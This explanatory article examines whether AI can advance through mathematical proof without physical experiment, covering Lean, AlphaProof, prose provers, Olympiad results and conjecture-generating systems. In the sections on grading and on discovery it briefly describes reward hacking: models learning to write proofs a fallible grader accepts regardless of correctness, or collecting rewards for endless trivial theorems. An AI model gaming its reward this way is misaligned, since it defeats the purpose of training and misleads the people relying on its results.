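# Mathematical proof and discovery as a route to AI progress without physical experiment

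## What is the claim, and what are its parts?

The claim is that mathematics gives artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole a way to improve without waiting for physical experiments. It arose because computers can check mathematical proofs and, in the 2020s, AI systems learned to write them. A chemist has to run a reaction to find out whether it works, but a mathematician can check a proof just by going through its steps, and a machine can do this faster and more strictly than any person. If machines can also produce the proofs, the whole cycle of attempt and correction can in principle run inside a data centre.

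The claim has three steps. First, feedback in mathematics comes from a program that checks a proof or confirms a proposed answer by calculation, so it requires no laboratory. Second, a system can therefore set itself problems, attempt them and learn from the corrections, at a pace that depends on how much computing it has. Third, the ability gained this way advances AI in general. Someone can accept the point about feedback but doubt the self-improvement, or accept both but doubt that skill at proofs helps the rest of AI.

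Lovre's online essay *A prediction on AI and mathematics* argues that AI systems should become superhuman first in pure mathematics, because it gives almost unlimited room for self-play, the method by which a game program gets stronger by playing against copies of itself. Lovre also claims that mathematical ability generalizes far and that the systems will soon find more efficient designs and training procedures for AI, so that "soon after superhuman AI mathematicians, we have superhuman everything." Lovre concedes that machine learning is partly empirical and that the systems will probably need to run "an experiment or two here or there", and much of the argument depends on whether so few would be enough.

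"AI progress" has three meanings in this argument, and they are easily confused. A system may get better at mathematics, proving theorems it could not prove a year earlier. It may get better at tasks in general, so that practice on proofs also improves its programming, legal analysis or planning. Or people may build better AI systems because a theorem, an algorithm or a mathematically skilled assistant helps them design the next one. One kind of progress can happen without another. A chess program can improve at chess for decades without learning anything else, and a new theorem about optimization might help engineers train a better network even if the system that proved it can only prove theorems.

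### Thought and the speed of the world

The claim answers an older objection, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly made in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that one can solve a problem just by thinking about it hard enough. He was writing against forecasts that a machine smarter than any human would appear and cure ageing shortly afterwards. He argued that reading and thinking alone cannot show how a cell ages. That requires experiments, which take days, months or years on living things because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. In his view, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argued that simulation does not avoid the delay, since people must test a simulation against the thing it simulates, and the test can go only as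 fast as that thing does.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects far more from AI than Kelly did but keeps the core of the objection. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) uses the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much extra intelligence helps with a task when something else is in short supply. He guesses that the limiting factors include the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials, and physical law. He thinks that more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, and that intelligence gets around many of these limits over time. But a large project may still have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce, especially where each experiment builds on the last.

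The factors on that list constrain mathematics less than most fields. Its objects are definitions, so mathematicians don't have to collect data with instruments, get consent from patients or wait for laboratory cultures to grow. They are still substantially limited by the intrinsic complexity of the problems and the physical limits on computing.

How far the exemption extends depends on what counts as an experiment. A physical experiment is a test that needs the material world, such as a drug trial. Patients must take the drug and the disease must run its course, which is why, as Amodei notes, experiments on humans often last years, or decades when they measure long-term outcomes. A company that doubled its computing budget might choose better candidate drugs, but the patients' bodies would not respond any faster.

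A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which are set by training it on examples. Although all of this happens on computers, a researcher with an idea for a better design usually cannot work out on paper how well the trained network will perform. She has to run a computational experiment, which needs no laboratory but does require training the network and measuring its performance. The measurement holds for one network of one size on one set of data, and a larger network may behave differently. Such experiments use up chips, electricity and time, and have to wait for one another, as laboratory experiments do.

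Checking a proof also means running a program, but the proof and the rules of logic determine the result before the program starts, and a correct proof covers every case at once. Once someone has proved that the sum of two even numbers is even, no one needs to test more pairs. Checking also usually takes little computing time. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a report in Japanese, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The report gives its length as some 17 million lines and says two independent checkers accepted it in about 3 and 28 minutes.

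"Without physical experiment" and "without experiment" are different claims. Deciding whether a mathematical proof is right requires no experiment of any kind. AI research depends heavily on training runs, which are themselves experiments, so it can at most do without physical experiments, and it still needs someone to build the chips.

We also can't infer much from a checker's speed about how long it takes to find something worth checking. Christian Szegedy (2019), in a draft of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. A few lines of code can test any given starting number, but Szegedy wrote that a proof for all of them was beyond the most ingenious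 mathematicians.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians adopt certain statements, called axioms, without proof and derive other statements from them by rules of logic. A textbook proof mixes prose and symbols and skips steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step in a fully specified language, so that a program can check it. People write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant.

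Most of the recent AI work uses a proof assistant called Lean. Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2014, according to a beginner's guide from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2024). Lean's companion library, Mathlib, contains formal definitions and theorems that volunteers have collected from across mathematics, and anyone writing a new proof can use them.

On paper, the proof that two even numbers have an even sum takes one line. If *m* is twice *a* and *n* is twice *b*, then *m* + *n* is twice *a* + *b*. In Lean, with Mathlib loaded, one can write it like this:

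```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem. They introduce two integers, `m` and `n` (ℤ stands for the integers), and two assumptions, `hm` that `m` is even and `hn` that `n` is even. The conclusion, that `m + n` is even, comes after the colon, and the word `by` opens the proof.

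Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals some number added to itself. The assumption `hm` therefore guarantees that such a number exists for `m` but does not specify it. The line that begins `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩` gives that number the name `a` and the equation `m = a + a` the name `ha`. The next line does the same for `n`, with `b` and the equation `n = b + b`.

To show that `m + n` is even, the proof must now give a number whose double is `m + n`. The line `use a + b` supplies that number, which leaves the equation `m + n = a + b + (a + b)` to prove. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces `m` with `a + a` and `n` with `b + b`. The command `ring` then proves the resulting equation, which follows from the ordinary rules of algebra.

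If the author had written `use a` instead, the last equation would be `a + a + (b + b) = a + a`, which is false unless `b` is zero. `ring` could not prove it and Lean would report an error, so no one with mathematical training would have to check the attempt to know it had failed.

Commands such as `use` and `ring` are tactics, instructions from which Lean builds the actual proof, a longer object that few people read. A small core program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects that proof. The proof refers to known theorems by name instead of repeating earlier mathematics, and according to *Introduction to Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, this sharing makes a library of 283,000 theorems feasible. Szegedy points out that a small, unchanging kernel lets people attach helper programs of any complexity to a proof assistant without endangering its correctness, because the kernel still has to check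 whatever those programs produce. A neural network can therefore serve as a helper program even if it is wrong nine times out of ten.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms that the proof uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three axioms on which Mathlib rests. The kernel checks the proof only against the statement as typed. If the author above had typed `Even (m + m)` by mistake, Lean would have accepted a valid proof of something trivial. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the original mathematical statement is a misformalization, which the kernel cannot detect.

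Formalization means translating ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language, and until recently people did nearly all of it by hand. By Szegedy's count, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Mathematicians measure part of the burden by the "de Bruijn factor", the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, and that this is why few of the field's theorems exist in Lean. To share the work, project leaders draw up a blueprint, which maps all the statements in a proof and how they depend on each other. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend took on single statements from the blueprint for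 the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers.

A mathematical statement can be formalized before anyone has proved it. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report a formal statement in Mathlib of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved at the time. An AI system can attempt to prove such a statement, and Lean can check the proof automatically.

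### From a checker to a way of learning

Most systems that write these proofs are built around language models, which are neural networks trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. A model that has seen enough Lean can write Lean, though much of it is wrong. Reinforcement learning improves the model further. The model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the network to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Scoring is the hard part in most fields, but a formal proof can be scored by whether the kernel accepts it. Researchers call a training signal that a program can compute in this way a verifiable reward.

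This makes mathematics similar to Go and chess, where programs surpassed every human by playing against themselves, but OpenAI described two differences in an early account of its work on formal mathematics. First, a Go player chooses among a finite number of moves, whereas a prover often has to invent something. The `a + b` in the proof above had to be invented, and a hard theorem may require an expression no one has ever written down. Second, a prover has no opponent. In self-play, a Go program faces an opponent exactly as good as itself, so the difficulty rises as the program improves. A prover works on a set of statements, and it learns nothing from them if they are all too hard or all too easy.

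The second step of the claim therefore needs a supply of problems as well as a way to judge solutions. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of a given domain and learns to pose challenging but provable conjectures and to prove them. The paper presents this as a first step. The researcher who first set out the wider argument at length had already asked whether a machine given only axioms would arrive at mathematics that anyone wants.

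### The case for mathematics as the exception

Szegedy worked at Google when he wrote both the draft and the published version, *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). His premise is that mathematical reasoning is reasoning about anything that people can specify exactly. Verifying a computer chip, showing that a program does what it should and deriving the consequences of a physical model are all mathematics in this sense. A machine that could learn to reason in every area of mathematics would therefore show something close to general intelligence. In the draft he predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, and he said the best chance of achieving this was to build a superhuman mathematician first.

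Szegedy's route depends on autoformalization, or formalization by machine. Almost all of mathematics exists only in human language, so a system that cannot read it has little to train on. A system that explored on its own would need a measure of which statements are interesting, and Szegedy knew of no way to define one. It might also develop an "alien mathematics" that people could hardly decipher. If the system learns to read and prove at the same time, each skill should improve the other, because better reasoning fills larger gaps in informal arguments and better translation provides more material to reason about. He warned that the system might train on its own bad translations and produce worse and worse ones, or master one area and never move on to the next.

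The translation half of the plan soon had some supporting evidence. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy, found that language models translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into a formal language. We can't infer much about research mathematics from this result, but it was surprising at the time because nobody had designed the models for the task.

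The weaker part of the claim is the word "general". Szegedy's argument covers the sciences "once they are formalized precisely", and for a physical theory this means deriving what the theory implies. Kelly's collider was supposed to answer a different question, whether the theory is true of the world. There is also some doubt about the "human level" standard. Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, an essay in a newsletter about mathematics and machines, discusses Szegedy's forecast of a "human level" reasoning engine and asks whether there is exactly one human level to reach.

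Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton, brought the subject to a wider audience at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025. Bennie Mols, who wrote up Arora's view for *Communications of the ACM*, reports in *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* (2025) that Arora thinks evidence of AI superintelligence is likely to appear first in mathematics. Arora's abstract, *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, traces scepticism to two beliefs. One is that the human origin of its training data limits what an AI system can achieve. The other is that machines cannot overcome the limits set by results such as Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Against the first belief, he cites systems that generate new data and learn from it.

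Arora's position is more careful than the titles suggest. In the abstract of a later talk, Princeton University's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, Arora calls self-improvement a "hypothesis", with evidence that it is feasible but also "important hurdles and open questions". Superintelligence could also appear first in mathematics simply because mathematical results are the easiest to check. That would not show that mathematics brings it about in other fields.

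The AI researcher Jacob Hilton makes almost exactly this claim in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. The forecast is undated, but he wrote it after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. He calls a system "vastly superhuman" if it can take a problem and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in, say, ten years. He thought this was a serious possibility within four to eight years.

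His first reason is that superhuman AI has historically taken only modest research effort where an automatic signal of success was easy to obtain, as in board games and video games. AI had also progressed extraordinarily fast in mathematics, from struggling with school arithmetic to Olympiad gold in four years. Given enough computing, two further ingredients seemed to him sufficient and within reach. One is the automatic generation of problems that are varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about and graded finely enough in difficulty to learn from. The other is reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics, so that the system is not rewarded for arguments that merely look right.

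However, Hilton does not hold the full claim. He expects AI to get better at mathematics but doubts that much of the skill would transfer to other work, and he thinks it plausible that AI in 2033 will automate no more than a few percent of the economy. He also excludes from his forecast the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. One reader replied that the forecast depends heavily on this exclusion, because a system with superhuman skill at anything easy to check could take over much of the programming that AI research relies on.

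In the same discussion, a reader questioned the role of formal proof. The reader suspected that the 2025 Olympiad results owed little to proof assistants and came from models that had become good at judging informal proofs, which is how human mathematicians have always worked. The respondent agreed about those results but argued that the training probably still relied on known answers, which are unavailable for problems no human has solved.

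## How does an AI system learn to find proofs?

AI systems learn to find proofs in two main ways. Some write formal proofs and train on the ones that a proof assistant accepts. Others write in ordinary prose, and training rewards them when their final answer matches a known one or when another model judges their argument sound. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a leading example of the formal method. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes it in enough detail to follow step by step.

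### Searching for a proof

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. Lean keeps a proof state, which lists the facts available and the goals still to prove. In the earlier proof about even numbers, the state after the two `obtain` lines contains the numbers `a` and `b`, the equations `m = a + a` and `n = b + b`, and one goal, `Even (m + n)`. The tactic `use a + b` then replaces that goal with an equation. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

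A neural network with 3 billion adjustable numbers takes the state as text. It produces a few tactics to try and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will take. Both the tactics and the estimate can be wrong, because the search can abandon a branch that doesn't lead to a proof.

The search builds a tree whose root is the original statement. Each tactic leads from one state to another. In every round, the program follows the most promising branch to a state it has not yet explored, and the network generates six tactics to try there. Lean runs them, and the program drops any that cause an error and merges any that lead to the same state. It then uses the network's estimate for the new state to update the estimates for all the states on the way back to the root.

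To decide which branch is most promising, the program gives each tactic a score:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (*n* + 1)

Hubert and colleagues set *Q* to 0.99 raised to the power of one less than the estimated number of steps left, so it is 1 for a goal one step from proof, 0.91 at ten steps and 0.37 at a hundred. *P* comes from the probability the network assigned to the tactic, *N* counts how often the program has tried any tactic from this state, *n* counts how often it has tried this one, and *c* is a weight. The second term shrinks as the program repeats a tactic, so the program sometimes returns to branches it has tried less often.

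Some tactics split a goal into parts that must all be proved. For example, to show that a number is both even and greater than ten, one can prove each property separately. Ordinary branches of the search tree are alternatives, so only one has to succeed. Because a split goal needs every part, AlphaProof rates it by its hardest part, the one with the longest estimated proof, and favours that part in the search. A split into parts of 5 and 45 steps counts as 45 steps, while a split into two parts of 25 counts as 25, which encourages the system to divide goals evenly.

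AlphaProof has no opponent, so it never has to commit to a move as a Go program does. It can keep the whole search tree until it finds a proof or reaches its search limit. The standard Lean software then rechecks any proof it finds from the beginning.

### The arithmetic of search

Without a network to guide it, this kind of search is hopeless for long proofs. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten tactics to choose from at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible paths. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need up to 10⁸⁸ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

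Now suppose a network picks a right step with probability 0.9. The chance of 100 right steps in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027, so the network succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. A computer can easily make that many. The success rate depends heavily on the network's accuracy. At 0.8 per step, it would succeed once in about 5 billion attempts, at 0.95 once in 169, and at 0.99 more than once in three.

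This calculation leaves out some things that make the search easier. There is usually more than one proof, Lean reports some mistakes immediately, and a tree search can return to the last good state instead of starting again. An intermediate result to aim for also helps. If someone supplies the right statement halfway through the 100-step proof, each half succeeds about once in 194 attempts, so the search takes about 388 short attempts instead of 38,000 long ones.

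The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is too optimistic because a model that misunderstands a problem is likely to misunderstand it again. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained several versions of a language model from the chip company NVIDIA to write proofs. They found that a second version solved problems the first could not, while doubling the attempts of a single version added little. The abstract of Arora's talk at Princeton University calls such traps "cognitive wells". Logic and complexity theory also impose limits that no network can remove.

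### Learning from successes

AlphaProof's network first learned by imitation. It trained on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used there. The next stage was reinforcement learning, which required many more statements than people had written in Lean.

Google DeepMind adapted its language model Gemini to translate mathematics problems into Lean. From about 1 million problems in ordinary language, it produced about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, a single translation was correct 60% of the time, and only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

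Szegedy warned that a system might train on its own bad translations and get worse. AlphaProof is largely safe from this because a bad translation is still a precise statement, which the system can try to prove or disprove. In half of its attempts, it tries to disprove the statement by proving its negation. If the translator turns a true theorem into a false claim, AlphaProof can still learn from refuting it.

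The system trains only on proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Other systems make a group of attempts at each problem and compare each attempt's score with the group's average. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, every score equals the average, and training doesn't favor any attempt over the others.

If one attempt in 38,000 succeeds, a group of 16 has about a 0.04% chance of including a success, so nearly all the computing spent on that problem is wasted. But the same network would prove a 20-step theorem about once in eight attempts, so a group of 16 would give it about two successes to learn from. If practice on such theorems raised its accuracy from 0.9 to 0.95 per step, the 100-step proof would take 169 attempts on average instead of 38,000. Practice on easier problems can therefore help the network solve harder ones,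 provided that the skill carries over and there are enough problems of intermediate difficulty.

When choosing training problems, AlphaProof gives the most weight to new problems and those it solves only some of the time. A problem that it has repeatedly failed to solve gets a tenth of that weight, and one that it has proved twelve times in a row gets a thousandth. The more often it has recently failed on a problem, the longer it searches for a proof, up to a limit.

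This main phase of training took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search per problem. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that level even with far more search, so the improvement came from learning and not just from searching more.

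### Practising for one problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem itself. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning because the training happens after the system receives the problem.

Gemini first writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations, analogous statements and lemmas that might help prove it. Other programs systematically alter the problem's assumptions and goals. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network then trains on these variants and the original problem, in the same way as before. Some variants are easy enough for the network to solve, so it can learn from those successes even though it has not solved the original.

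Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The Olympiad set excluded geometry problems, which were hard to express in Lean with the library available at the time.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
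| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used a thousand times as much computing in the last row as in the second and solved about 15 to 17 percentage points more of the problems. With the largest budget, it solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

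The method still needs a person to supply the target, whereas a system such as Minimo poses its own conjectures.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of the 42 points, one below the threshold for gold. AlphaProof earned 21 points by solving two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. The other seven came from AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a program that deduces facts about geometric figures. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

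Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have two sessions of four and a half hours. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 solved a problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal statement. AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time training for each of its solutions.

Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and spent a whole day on unsuccessful first attempts at one of the combinatorics problems. The company's automatic translator correctly translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved, but only in a side experiment.

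AlphaProof also depended on an informal model to propose answers to some problems. A problem may ask for all the functions with a certain property, and a prover needs a proposed answer before it has a statement to prove. The researchers had Gemini generate 500 candidates for each such problem. AlphaProof quickly refuted 99% of the wrong ones for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth.

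### Proofs in prose

A year later, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini called Deep Think, which read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the competition's time limit, with no translation into Lean. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, as Google DeepMind (2025) reported with confirmation from the IMO's president. An experimental OpenAI model that wrote in prose also reached gold-medal level. The Express Tribune reports that 67 of the 630 students won gold.

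Neither model used tools or the internet, according to the programmer Simon Willison. He quotes Google as saying it gave Gemini a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems.

Training a model to write proofs in prose is harder to automate because no kernel can check them. If the problem asks for a number, a program can compare the model's answer with the known one. But a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no answer to compare. Another model can grade the whole argument instead.

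Moshkov and colleagues have published their models, data and code. They began with NVIDIA's general-purpose model Nemotron 3 Ultra. For reinforcement learning, they chose 9,597 problems that it had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, according to a grading model. Like AlphaProof, it trained on problems neither too easy nor too hard for it. They trained another version on about 415,000 worked examples. More than half of these showed how to judge a proof rather than write one, and about 52,000 others showed how to check whether such a judgement was sound.

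In the 2026 Olympiad, their system began with 384 attempts at each problem. Two trained versions of the model each judged every attempt eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, it sent the best attempts back for revision with the graders' criticisms. The system scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

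The graders had estimated about 32 points, and a separate panel of models that Moshkov and colleagues consulted afterwards gave about the same estimate. The error was small, two points out of 42, but it came entirely from the two hardest problems for the system, which it had failed to solve. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. If so, adding more graders of the same kind would not help.

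### The routes converge

Many formal provers now reason in prose before they write Lean. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that works through a problem in ordinary language and then writes a whole formal proof, without AlphaProof's step-by-step tree search. If Lean rejects the proof, the model uses the error messages to try again, up to twice.

Lin and colleagues put much of their effort into giving the prover problems of the right difficulty. When the prover fails, Lean can extract the goals still open, and these become new and often easier problems. A language model also writes simpler versions of problems the prover can't solve and harder versions of those it can. During reinforcement learning, the prover trains only on problems it solves at least once but in no more than 75% of its attempts.

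Results from Goedel-Prover-V2 suggest that good training can make up for a model's smaller size. On MiniF2F, a set of formal problems mostly at high-school competition level, the larger version solved 88.1% within 32 attempts. The smaller version solved 84.6%, slightly more than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model over 80 times its size. But Lin and colleagues used DeepSeek's prover to generate the first training examples, so the smaller model's performance depended partly on DeepSeek's work.

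They also found that late in training, the prover became more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in 32 attempts, because they had become too similar. They reduced this problem by averaging the trained network with the one they had started from.

People can also find a proof in prose first and formalize it later. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a paper by the mathematician Johannes Schmitt with proofs by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other AI tools then produced the Lean versions. Magenta, another system that attempted the 2026 Olympiad, combines prose reasoning with Lean. A final judge compares the two versions and rejects a solution if the prose contains an argument that the formal proof leaves out (*Magenta*, 2026).

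The strongest systems of 2026 seem to be general language models that do much of their reasoning in prose and can use Lean to check the result. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at that year's Olympiad, where only seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. Xiaohongshu described its result as a first for a large language model.

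The best example from research is Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he steered the work towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof. The announcement did not say which version of Claude he used, so we can't tell from it how much of the model's training involved Lean.

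### Formal checking or better grading?

People disagree about which kind of feedback is responsible for the recent gains. The reader who replied to Hilton thought models had simply become good at judging informal proofs. Google DeepMind dropped Lean from its Olympiad entry between 2024 and 2025 and got a higher score in much less time, which supports this view. But the underlying language model had also improved, so the comparison doesn't show how much the grading contributed.

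Formal systems also did well in 2025. Harmonic, a start-up, reached gold-medal level with Aristotle, which checked its solutions in Lean (The Decoder, *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*, 2025). Either method can therefore earn a gold medal, so contest scores alone can't settle the question.

Goedel-Prover-V2 provides more direct evidence that formal feedback helps. When its larger version was given Lean's error messages and could revise its proofs, its score on MiniF2F rose only from 88.1% to 90.4%. On the harder Putnam problems, the number solved within 32 attempts rose from the low forties to 57. Some of this gain may come from the extra text the model could write while revising, but the error messages probably helped too.

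Hubert and colleagues argue that formal checking matters most for problems that nobody has solved. A grader trained on existing proofs may miss a mistake in a new kind of argument. The errors in the 2026 Olympiad fit this concern. A model trained on a fallible grader's judgements can learn to write proofs that the grader accepts whether or not they are correct, and this is more likely on problems that are hard for the grader. Lean's kernel, by contrast, applies the same rules to every proof, however difficult.

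However, training in a formal language works only where a person or program can translate the mathematics into that language correctly. AlphaProof's translator did worst in combinatorics, which was also AlphaProof's weakest subject at the Olympiad. A system that writes proofs in prose can attempt such a problem without translating it.

The evidence so far suggests that better reasoning in prose explains most of the progress in competitions since 2024, while formal checking has become more valuable as proofs get longer and fewer people can judge them. If so, the first step of the general claim needs a qualification, because although feedback in mathematics does not require a laboratory, some of the best systems get part of it from another model's grading. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same problems, reward one for proofs that Lean accepts and the other for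 proofs that a grader model accepts, and compare them on problems new to both.

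## Where do new problems and concepts come from?

So far, new problems and concepts have come mostly from people. AlphaProof trained on translations of problems people wrote, and the variants it practises on start from a target a person supplied. To go further by itself, a system must also choose what to prove. It must define new objects too, because mathematicians often make progress by finding the right concept, after which the proof can be easy.

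A proof assistant's rules determine whether a proof is correct, but not which statement is worth proving. Go, by contrast, has a fixed starting position and rules that determine who wins, as Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*.

### True and worthless

Propositional logic deals with whole statements joined by words such as "not" and "if … then". *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) uses a version with three axioms, two of which are enough to prove a first theorem. The arrow means "if … then", and each letter stands for any statement.

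- Axiom 1: A → (B → A)
- Axiom 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which lets one conclude Y from X and X → Y. One can then prove in five lines that every statement implies itself.

1. A → ((B → A) → A), from axiom 1 with B → A in place of B
2. (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A)), from axiom 2 with B → A in place of B and A in place of C
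3. (A → (B → A)) → (A → A), from lines 1 and 2
4. A → (B → A), which is axiom 1
5. A → A, from lines 3 and 4

A program can keep proving theorems from here forever. For any theorem X, axiom 1 gives X → (B → X), and modus ponens then gives B → X. The program can therefore prove B → (A → A), then C → (B → (A → A)), and so on. These theorems are all new and correctly proved, but no mathematician would want to read them.

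Trivial theorems also multiply quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) considers a program that joins every pair of its latest theorems with "and". Ten theorems become 100, then 10,000, and after five rounds there are 10³². A proof assistant's kernel would accept them all, so a system rewarded for every new theorem could collect rewards without limit and learn nothing useful.

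### A loop for discovery

Barkeshli and colleagues describe mathematical discovery as a loop with four steps. The system first picks a theorem to prove or a problem to solve. It then works on it for a limited time and keeps any partial results. Next, it learns from the attempt by training its networks and by turning recurring arguments into lemmas or definitions. Finally, it decides what to store. It can't store everything, because each stored theorem adds an option to consider at every step of a later search.

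Without lemmas and definitions, proofs soon become too long to find. A better prover can find somewhat longer ones, but to get much further, a system has to shorten the proofs.

Barkeshli and colleagues describe the "acid test" as whether a system keeps making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs. As far as they knew in April 2026, no system had passed it.

Discovery systems can be divided into deductive and inductive ones. A deductive system states its conjectures in formal logic, tries to prove them and builds on the resulting theorems. An inductive system looks for a pattern that holds in every example in a collection and offers it as a conjecture. Graffiti, an early inductive program, proposed inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of points and lines, and checked them against a database of graphs. Its conjectures led to many published papers,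 but it could not prove them, and its users chose which objects and properties it should consider.

The best-known ancestor of these systems is the Automated Mathematician (AM), from Douglas Lenat's 1976 thesis. According to Poesia and colleagues, AM arrived at the definition of prime numbers and conjectured that every whole number above one is a product of primes in only one way. It judged its conjectures by a set of principles and by evidence it had collected, and didn't try to prove them. So a program could reach good concepts fifty years ago, although mathematicians already knew these ones.

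### Starting from axioms

Poesia and colleagues built Minimo, in which one language model both writes conjectures and guides the search for proofs. The model's adjustable numbers start out random, so it would normally produce gibberish. To prevent this, a program restricts it at each point to symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. The researchers ran Minimo separately on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, the study of operations that can be combined and undone. In each of five rounds, Minimo wrote 200 conjectures and tried to prove them.

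Minimo trains a model to write conjectures that are hard but provable. It measures difficulty by how low a probability the model assigned to the steps of the proof. Statements whose proofs are in the least likely tenth count as hard, and the model trains to write more like them. As the prover improves, statements that used to be hard become easy, so the conjectures have to keep getting harder.

At first, Minimo's model could prove only about 10–20% of its conjectures, but it could learn from failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 must fail, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and the model then trains on that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. Without this relabelling, the model ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

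Over the five rounds, the longest proofs grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. Minimo also got better at proving 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean, none of which it had trained on. Only the final version could prove that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1, which requires induction.

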